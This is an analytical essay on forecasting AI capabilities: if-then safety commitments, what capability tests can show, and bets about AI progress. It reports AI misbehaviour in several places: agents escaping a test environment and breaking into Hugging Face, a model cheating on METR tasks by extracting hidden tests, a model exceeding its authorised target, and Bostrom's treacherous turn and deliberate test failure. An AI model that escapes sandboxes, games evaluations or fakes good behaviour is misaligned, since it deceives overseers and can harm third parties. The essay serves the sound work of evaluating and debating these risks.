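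The argument about information is good, but the standard is too high. Nobody fully understands a new technology's effects before people use it, and Karnofsky thinks we will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. A regulator has to choose a lower standard, and how low it is determines whether a developer can meet it by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than 0.5% of uses, a developer needs about 600 independent trials without a failure. To meet Price's aviation standard of 1 in 10 million, it would need about 30 million. No developer could run that many realistic trials of a catastrophe, so a safety case for an extreme risk has to rely on an argument for why the failure can't happen.

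The easiest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do the harm in question. Once a company accepts that a model has reached a capability level such as Critical, it has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold against a capable system or a determined user, which is harder to show.

A government can also ask for evidence without making approval depend on it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulators who demand too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They say that calls for evidence-based policy helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Those comparisons are imperfect, because scientists could already measure harm from smoking and burning coal, while A hasn't happened. But the comparisons aren't needed to support their main proposal,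 which is that the first AI regulations should help people find and study the risks.

These rules place only a burden of production on developers, who must disclose what they know. The rules have few downsides, so the threshold for adopting them is low. The information disclosed would help the referee as much as the minister.

### Triggers that come too late

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a proposal for an international treaty, recommended if-then commitments. A reader objected that this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. A short post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, develops the complaint by imagining the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears to deceive its developers. It says that systems have since met or nearly met these triggers, but few people acted because each one seemed less alarming by the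 time it arrived. The post concludes that companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is.

This goes too far if any doubt is enough to trigger the commitment. Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the commitment would always apply and would amount to an unconditional pause. To keep the commitment conditional, someone has to say how much doubt is enough. The post is more persuasive as a warning that people move their triggers as capabilities approach them.

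There is also evidence that harm can come before the trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, but Astra did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the models involved had not set off that trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident, along with the early evidence about Astra, as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

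Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that the commitment applies when tests suggest a capability is near. The size of the buffer depends on how fast systems improve and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of three working months, about 500 hours, and the safeguards take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that year, so the commitment has to take effect at about 50 hours. It can take effect at about 138 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days.

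By the autumn of 2026, the leading systems had a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. If the faster trend continues, a minister who wants a year's notice would have to set the trigger only slightly above what systems can already do. She would then pay for most of the safeguards before anyone had proved A, so the commitment would save her little compared with starting at once.

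## What counts as demonstrating a capability

A trigger for safeguards works only if people can agree on whether a system has reached it. The forecaster and the referee have the same problem with the claim that AI will do months-long research unaided by the end of 2028. The usual evidence is a demonstration, meaning a test or real use in which people observe a system doing what was claimed. A success is usually stronger evidence that the system has the capability than a failure is that it lacks it.

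### What a failure shows

If an AI system exploits a security flaw, it can exploit flaws of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests set a lower bound on a system's abilities but no upper bound. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When another team gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

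Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a system lacks an ability. METR lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the inputs to a 2026 progress report. How much a failure shows depends on how often a capable system would fail the same test. Suppose the referee starts at even odds that a system has some ability, and a system without it always fails. If the test is so badly set up that a capable system would fail 90% of the time, a failure lowers his estimate only to 47%. If the testers have worked hard to bring out the system's abilities, so that a capable one would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers it to 9%. A referee who cites a failure should therefore say how hard the testers tried.

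### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score.

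OpenAI had complained about the official harness five weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

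Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. Its 62.7% on the Standard harness shows how it compares with other models under the same conditions, while its 99.9% with the adapter shows what it can do with the features its developer built for it. Many people compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

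The higher score is more relevant to A, because A is about what AI systems can do and no company would wipe its research agent's memory after every step. The adapter also uses features that any developer can use. If engineers had to write special software for each research project, that would be human help, and the forecaster couldn't count the result.

### When a success is not a success

A success sets a lower bound on a system's capability only if someone has checked how the system achieved it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that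 gave the expected answer.

Sol's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The last row's figure of 270 hours would already put Sol about halfway to a three-month horizon, which is about 500 hours. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

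Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures how well Sol can get a passing mark, which is a real skill but not the one the forecaster is claiming. The figure that counts cheating as failure is the best one to quote, because METR had adopted that rule before it tested Sol.

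METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to interpret an unclear measurement, but a forecaster can't then cite Sol as further evidence for the trend.

### How often it has to work

One honest success shows that a system can do a task, but not that anyone can rely on it. METR therefore reports time horizons at an 80% success rate as well as at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both figures from METR's data:

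| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini's horizon at 50% reliability but a shorter one at 80%. The uncertainty is large enough that the order at 80% could be due to chance. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 20 seconds at 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the 20-second figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

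A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks about as long as its time horizon. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, GPT-5 would fail all six of METR's runs on only about one task in 64. Success evidently depends a lot on the kind of task, so trying again after a failure will often not help.

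This is also why an agent can give a spectacular demonstration and still have a modest time horizon. METR's progress report says that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how well the same agents would choose a research question.

To show reliability, the forecaster needs repeated successes. If a system completes five projects out of five, she can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 50%. For a rate above 80%, she needs 14 out of 14. This assumes that the projects are a random sample of those her claim covers. A company that publishes only its best result out of many provides much weaker evidence.

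A leaves open whether one completed project is enough. The referee and the forecaster should settle that now, because B (much faster AI progress) probably requires AI systems to do such research routinely. A 50% success rate might be enough for B if software can tell good results from bad, since a company can run several projects and keep those that work. If researchers have to read every report to find the good ones, the systems still need human help.

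### A trial that found no difference

A null result, in which an experiment finds no clear effect, is easy to mistake for proof that there is none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on biology tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), and five without (6.6%).

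So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result therefore had about a 64% chance if the models doubled the odds and about a 95% chance if they made no difference, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should still give the doubling a 40% chance. The same calculation for a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, gives 22%.

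The trial is much better evidence against high completion rates. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the language-model group, or about 21 people, would finish, but four did.

There were also signs of a smaller benefit. The language-model group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis because so few people had finished. They label it post hoc, and it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

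GPT-4 Turbo's 5% was misleading because the testers hadn't used the model well. This trial tested a claim about novices, so clumsy use of the models was part of what it was meant to measure. The participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those given the models never uploaded an image for them to analyse. The result may not hold for experts, people with more practice, or models released since.

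### From today's tests to tomorrow's systems

Leading language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but anyone who therefore expected novices to do far better in the laboratory with their help was assuming that the tests measured the abilities that matter there. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list assumptions of this kind and argue that regulators should require developers to publish and defend them.

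To conclude from tests that a present system is safe, a developer has to assume that the testers have thought of every way it could do harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out the system's full abilities. All three assumptions are harder to defend for future systems. Developers hope to see a *precursor*, a lesser ability that appears before the dangerous one, and this requires four more assumptions:

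- The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor.
- The gap between them is long enough for testers to notice the precursor in time.
- Testers are tracking everything that makes systems more capable, including better data and training methods as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

If each of the seven assumptions has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 30%. If they are independent, it is 48%.

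Barnett and Thiergart would halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. They also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so their rule would probably stop most advanced AI development today. Requiring developers to publish the assumptions is easier to defend, because it helps outsiders judge the tests whether or not they support a halt.

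The list is for developers who want to show that a system is not dangerous. They need a test that every dangerous system would pass, so that failing it is evidence of safety. A forecaster instead needs a test that only a highly capable system would pass. Fixing a simple bug would suit the developer, because any system that can do months of research can fix one, but passing that test would be almost no evidence of high capability.

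A capability test can be much narrower than the claim it is used to assess. In an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it called preliminary, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a restricted version of a public AI research contest, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Any conclusion about the whole company's research depends on how well the five tasks represent that research.

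### Moved goalposts and better tests

Sceptics sometimes say a test was never good after a system passes it, and enthusiasts sometimes say the same after a system fails. Either may be right, since many tests turn out to be flawed. It is useful to check whether they stated their criterion before the result.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite the 99.9% score. This was consistent with its earlier position, since by its own account it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It had also expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when they solved the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported this as a milestone. It would have been moving the goalposts if it had instead said that the number of moves never mattered.

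OpenAI complained about the harness only after Sol's low score, so the complaint deserved some suspicion as a defence of Sol. OpenAI partly answered that suspicion by running the experiment. The suspicion doesn't apply when the complaint is used as a standard for judging Astra, because OpenAI made it before Astra's results.

People can also have good reasons to change a test after seeing results. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, so the change made progress look faster. But METR explained its reasons, applied the new tasks to both strong and weak models, and published the old figures beside the new ones. Hong and colleagues relaxed a pipetting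 standard on the second day, when few participants had met it, but did so for both groups and recorded the change.

Someone who changes a criterion after the result should identify the flaw in the old one, apply the new one to every system and keep the old score on record. The November update to METR's tests, which added open-ended work, is easy to defend by this standard because METR had already warned that its tasks were tidier than real jobs. Kapoor, who had criticised estimates of extinction risk with Narayanan, welcomed the change, according to Newsroom America.

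Bayes' rule implies that a referee who would move the goalpost after a system passes a test can't cite a failure on that test against the forecaster. Suppose the referee gives A a 10% chance and thinks a system has a 20% chance of passing a certain test this year. If a pass would raise his estimate to 30%, a failure must lower it to 5%, because his present estimate has to equal the average of his possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). If he would stay at 10% after a pass, he has to stay there after a failure too.

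### Good behaviour that counts for nothing

Some warnings about AI seem to break this rule in the other direction. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* criticises an argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom had proposed testing an advanced AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a hostile system might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called the *treacherous turn*. It might also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable.

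Danaher, a law lecturer, compares Bostrom's argument with one in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against a good God. *Sceptical theists* answer that humans know too little about God's reasons to infer that the suffering really is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude an AI system is safe just because it seems safe.

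Danaher thinks this could lead to two conclusions. One is that Bostrom's argument is absurd, because it would make people suspect that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already hiding its intelligence, and because engineers successfully rely on past behaviour all the time. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is, in which case people should shut down AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks both sides to say how probable a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

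The best reply to the charge of absurdity is that good behaviour is weak evidence only if the system could be faking it. To fake it, a system has to recognise a test, work out what the testers want and hide its plans. People can check for those abilities, and nobody had reason to think Watson had them. METR (2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning even when told to, and was unreliable at complex tasks that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes. Those claims could have turned out to be false, so they are evidence about the risk.

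A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Suppose a safe system always stays within its limits, while a dangerous one that can't recognise tests exceeds them half the time. Five clean trials are then 32 times as probable from the safe system. If the dangerous system recognises tests and stays within its limits in 99% of them, five clean trials are only about 1.05 times as probable from the safe one.

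In its report on Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. METR added that much less misbehaviour in future models could increase its concern. This may seem to support Danaher's complaint, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which either outcome can be bad news but not both. METR says it would also need deep access to a company's internal systems.

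A person who discounts good behaviour should be able to name other evidence that would reassure them. Bostrom suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system might also disguise its thoughts if it suspected people were monitoring them. If someone uses that possibility to dismiss every inspection as well as every test, Danaher's objection succeeds.

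## What bets about AI progress can and cannot settle

Two people who bet on a capability have to agree beforehand on what would count as having it. The referee and the forecaster haven't yet done this for A (unaided months-long AI research by the end of 2028), so a bet would be useful for that reason alone. It would also limit what each could plausibly claim to believe, since people don't usually accept bets on which they expect to lose money.

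### Turning odds into probabilities

Suppose the forecaster stakes x on a claim and wins y if it comes true. The calculation is the same as for acting on an uncertain warning, so the bet is in her favour when her probability for the claim, p, is high enough:

p > x / (x + y)

A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, offered a bet to someone who gave a 25% chance to AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The person would either lose $1,000 or gain $3,000, and the reader argued that anyone who believed the 25% should accept. But 1,000/4,000 is exactly 25%, so the person would only expect to break even and had no reason to go to the trouble. The reader also wanted to bet on whether employment in knowledge work would collapse, which might not happen by 2027 even if AI could do the jobs.

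A much larger bet, on economic growth, followed in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per head in the United States rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The terms rule out a rebound from a recession, and they count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

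The bet breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. MacAskill's side presumably puts the probability above that and Moll's side below it, but the bet doesn't show how far apart they are. MacAskill could give explosive growth a one in four chance, think he will probably lose, and still be right to accept.

### The case for betting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks academics get rewarded for telling a good story more than for being right. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), he proposed markets where people would bet on scientific questions and journalists would report the odds as the current consensus. If a ticket that pays $10 when a claim proves true sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

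Hanson's best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Other scientists called it impossible, and it won acceptance only decades after his death. In Hanson's market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to leave that figure alone or bet money to lower it. Nobody in this market has to prove a claim before others take it seriously, and anyone who thinks the odds are wrong has a reason to correct them.

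Wegener, like the bacterial theory of ulcers, is a favourable example. Hanson's market would also need judges for questions that might take a century to settle, and enough traders to make the price meaningful. Hanson replied that peer review needs judges too, and that research funders could pay for an automatic trader that always offers to buy or sell.

Hanson's market would also let people bet on whether B (much faster AI progress) will happen if A does, without taking a position on A. Suppose a ticket that pays $10 if A happens costs $5, and a ticket that pays $10 if both A and B happen costs $3. These prices imply a 60% chance of B if A happens. Two people can do the same thing without a market by agreeing to cancel their bet on B if A turns out false. But a referee who gives A a 1% chance would expect the bet to be cancelled 99 times in 100, so he may not bother to make it.

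Another argument for betting is that it discourages insincere forecasts. In 2012, Nate Silver offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of the New York Times, which published his blog, disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a sincere forecaster should accept either side of a bet at his own odds, even if a coin toss decides which. Someone who claims 80% but believes 50% would expect to lose $30 on average by staking $80 to win $20, while someone who believes 80% would expect to break even.

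### What a refusal shows

Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often and usually wins, wrote on Econlib (2016) that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". A reader replied that willingness to bet depends on risk aversion as well as confidence.

People may also accept bets they don't believe in. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, points out that a bet can offset another risk. A programmer who would lose her job if some event happened might bet on it at odds that imply a 10% chance, even though she thinks it only 5% likely, because the winnings would insure her against the loss. Tabarrok replies in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that most bets are hard to offset in this way, and that having to bet makes people think more carefully. This is probably true of small bets on odd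 questions, but less so of bets on AI, because AI could affect the bettor's job and savings.

Tyler Cowen worried that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas, and suggested that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that a portfolio combines too many questions, while a bet can isolate one. He also argued on Econlib that someone who predicts low unemployment needn't buy shares, since share prices may already reflect that prediction. For the same reason, a forecaster can believe a speculative claim about AI capabilities without owning shares in AI companies.

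Refusing a bet reveals most about a person's confidence when the terms are clear, the stake is small and the odds strongly favour her, given what she claims to believe. If a sceptic gives A a 1% chance, she should expect to earn $8.90 on average by betting $100 to win $10 if A fails. If she declines and can't say why, she may be less certain than she claims, but her refusal is hardly any evidence about A.

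### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later set out the terms of their bet, which was for reputation rather than money. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% when Yudkowsky didn't give a higher number.

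In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced gold-level results. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should therefore raise their confidence in Yudkowsky from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the observer's confidence in him would have risen only to 52%.

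Christiano first suggested that someone who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him if Yudkowsky won their bet on a mathematics contest. That would raise Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 67%, which may be too much, because their guesses about one contest weren't a thorough test of how each man thinks about AI. A commenter objected that neither had spent much time on the question and proposed a ratio of about 1.05, which would raise Yudkowsky's share to only about 51%. Christiano accepted that his figure was unreasonable as a general prescription.

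Yudkowsky also won the bet without expecting the result. He had given it only a 16% chance, and when Christiano posted the terms, traders on the prediction site Manifold were much more optimistic than either man. One of them bet the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%. Those traders deserve more credit than Yudkowsky for foreseeing the gold medal, if anyone does.

Christiano also made a more specific forecast, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem (usually the sixth, under his rules), and no system did so by the deadline. Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for this, so it can't be scored as part of their contest. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, so Christiano's forecast would have turned out badly if the deadline had been one year later.

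The most useful part of the wager may be that Christiano wrote beforehand how losing would change his mind, because a sceptic who does this can't easily dismiss the result afterwards. He said a loss might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double his odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating the gold medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. He added that he would update somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

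### Settling on what was promised

The Olympiad wager was settled amicably, but its terms could have caused trouble. Yudkowsky had at one point forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final version required an AI built before the contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. A separate market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), was about whether some members of the public would be able to use such a system on the problems, and it resolved to "no" for the same Olympiad. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reported that some mathematicians were cautious about the gold medals because the companies had disclosed so little about their models.

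Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on image generators shows that a bettor can be right about the pace of progress and still misjudge when he has won. He bet a reader that within three years an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes, including one of a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. About three months later, he announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so robots had replaced them in the test, and readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 he declared victory again, after a newer OpenAI model had drawn all five scenes.

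Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, has more careful terms. ChatGPT had scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan claimed in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. Each man staked $500. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI he selects gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam.

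Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam on which ChatGPT had got a D. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had thought an even mix of As and Bs plausible by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of the at least five As Barnett needed would have been 7/64, or 11%. Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on his base rates, but he didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right for a very capable system, since one with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would still get fewer than five As 11% of the time.

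Caplan worried that GPT-4 had seen his old exam during training, so he tested it on one from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest mark in the class. But when the economist Steven Landsburg gave GPT-4 questions from his exams, it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Someone whose bet used Landsburg's exam instead of Caplan's would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same system.

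A bet that covers several different tasks depends less on the choice of any one task. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

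To expect a profit from the bet, Brundage needs to think his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Marcus needs to think his own chance is above only 9%, so the odds show almost nothing about his confidence, and he and Brundage warn readers not to take them as a sign that he has doubts. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, with 54 forecasters, gave Marcus an 83% chance. On that estimate, Brundage would lose more than $16,000 on average. The bet is still open, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that early forecast is little guide to the result.

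### Who bets, and about what

People choose which bets to make, so a list of bets isn't a fair sample of disagreements about AI. A reader of Bryan Caplan's blog, Bet On It, suggested that Caplan picks questions on which the other side is obviously irrational. If so, his winning record mostly shows that he is good at finding people willing to make bad bets. It is weaker evidence of how he would do on questions where well-informed people disagree.

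The most important disagreements may be the hardest to bet on. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but couldn't find one that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky suggested that, on Christiano's view, the world economy was more likely to double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. They bet on an Olympiad partly because it would be settled in time.

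Small stakes also limit what a bet can show. Caplan can easily afford to lose $500, and a reputation can survive one bad forecast. The growth bet has stakes that most people would notice, which may be why Tabarrok, who said he would side with Moll, thought neither side was bluffing (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). But nobody has put the money aside, and each bettor is relying on the others to pay up, possibly more than seven years later.

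### When the winnings would be worthless

Someone who expects a catastrophe has little reason to make an ordinary bet on it, because she would never collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

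Caplan's doomsday bet works much more like a loan than a wager. His money would double in 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If the world ends, he doesn't get his $200, but he would also have lost anything he had invested elsewhere. If it doesn't end, he does better than an investor who earned less than 5.5%. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since mortgages wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either.

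Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore shows little about how likely he thought doomsday was. He said so himself, and explained that the idea began as a joke about exploiting Caplan's talent for winning bets. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, and he wanted Caplan to win this one. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a similar later deal with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and owes $500 in 2030.

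Even without a catastrophe, money may be worth less to the winner in some outcomes than in others. An August 2026 post, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that donations would do far less good after fast AI arrives, because people would be dead, or the outcome already decided, or funding plentiful. If a dollar won is worth only a fraction k of a dollar lost, the break-even probability becomes

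p > x / (x + ky)

In the growth bet, MacAskill risks $1 for every $4 he could win, so people infer that he needs a probability of explosive growth above 20%. That is correct only if a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not explosive growth happens. If money is worth half as much to him in a world of explosive growth, he needs a probability above 33%, and if it is worth a tenth as much, he needs one above 71%. Moll's losses would also hurt him less in that world, so he could accept the bet at a higher probability of explosive growth.

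*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms of Karnofsky's bet with Caplan. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, but $5,000 might buy him very little if output had halved. A win would also leave open whether the optimists or the pessimists about AI had been right. Karnofsky also has to trust Caplan, who decides which of them has won.

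### Interest rates as a bet on AI

One person borrowing $100 because the world might end doesn't affect interest rates, but they would rise if millions of people did the same. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

They considered two possibilities. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either expectation should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula from economics, simplified, is

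r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their own spending, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. With growth of 15%, it would be 16%. Long-term real rates were far below that in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was not close or markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could try to profit from the error.

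The argument from interest rates has an advantage over private bets, because bond markets involve enormous sums and investors have strong reasons to get prices right. It is good evidence that investors as a group didn't confidently expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of it. If investors saw a 10% chance of 15% growth in a particular year, and otherwise expected 2%, the interest rate for that year would be only about 1.2 percentage points higher. A 5% chance of extinction over ten years would add about half a point a year. Central banks and government borrowing can easily move rates by that much.

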